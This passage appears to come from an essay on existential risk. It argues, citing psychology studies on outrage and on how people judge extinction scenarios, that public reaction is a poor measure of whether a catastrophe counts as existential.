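Outrage is a poor measure of the size of a loss. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which 899 adults eligible for jury service judged companies whose products had injured people. They were equally outraged by a company's behaviour whether the injury was severe or mild, although the severity affected how much they wanted to punish the company. The definitions of existential catastrophe set a threshold for how much humanity loses. Because outrage hardly changes with the size of the harm, it can't show whether a catastrophe reaches that threshold.

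People's first reactions to extinction don't follow the definitions closely either. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment rated the impact of existential risks from AI about the same as that of immediate harms. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to compare a world without a catastrophe, one in which most people die and one in which everyone dies. The researchers classed participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they saw a greater difference between the last two outcomes than between the first two. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 19 per cent found extinction uniquely bad when given no further information, compared with 67 per cent when told that survivors would go on to an extremely good future.

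The researchers changed people's judgements by telling them what humanity stood to lose, without introducing a perpetrator. If public reaction determined what counts as existential, extinction would qualify for most people in one group but few in the other, even though everyone dies in the scenarios both groups judged.
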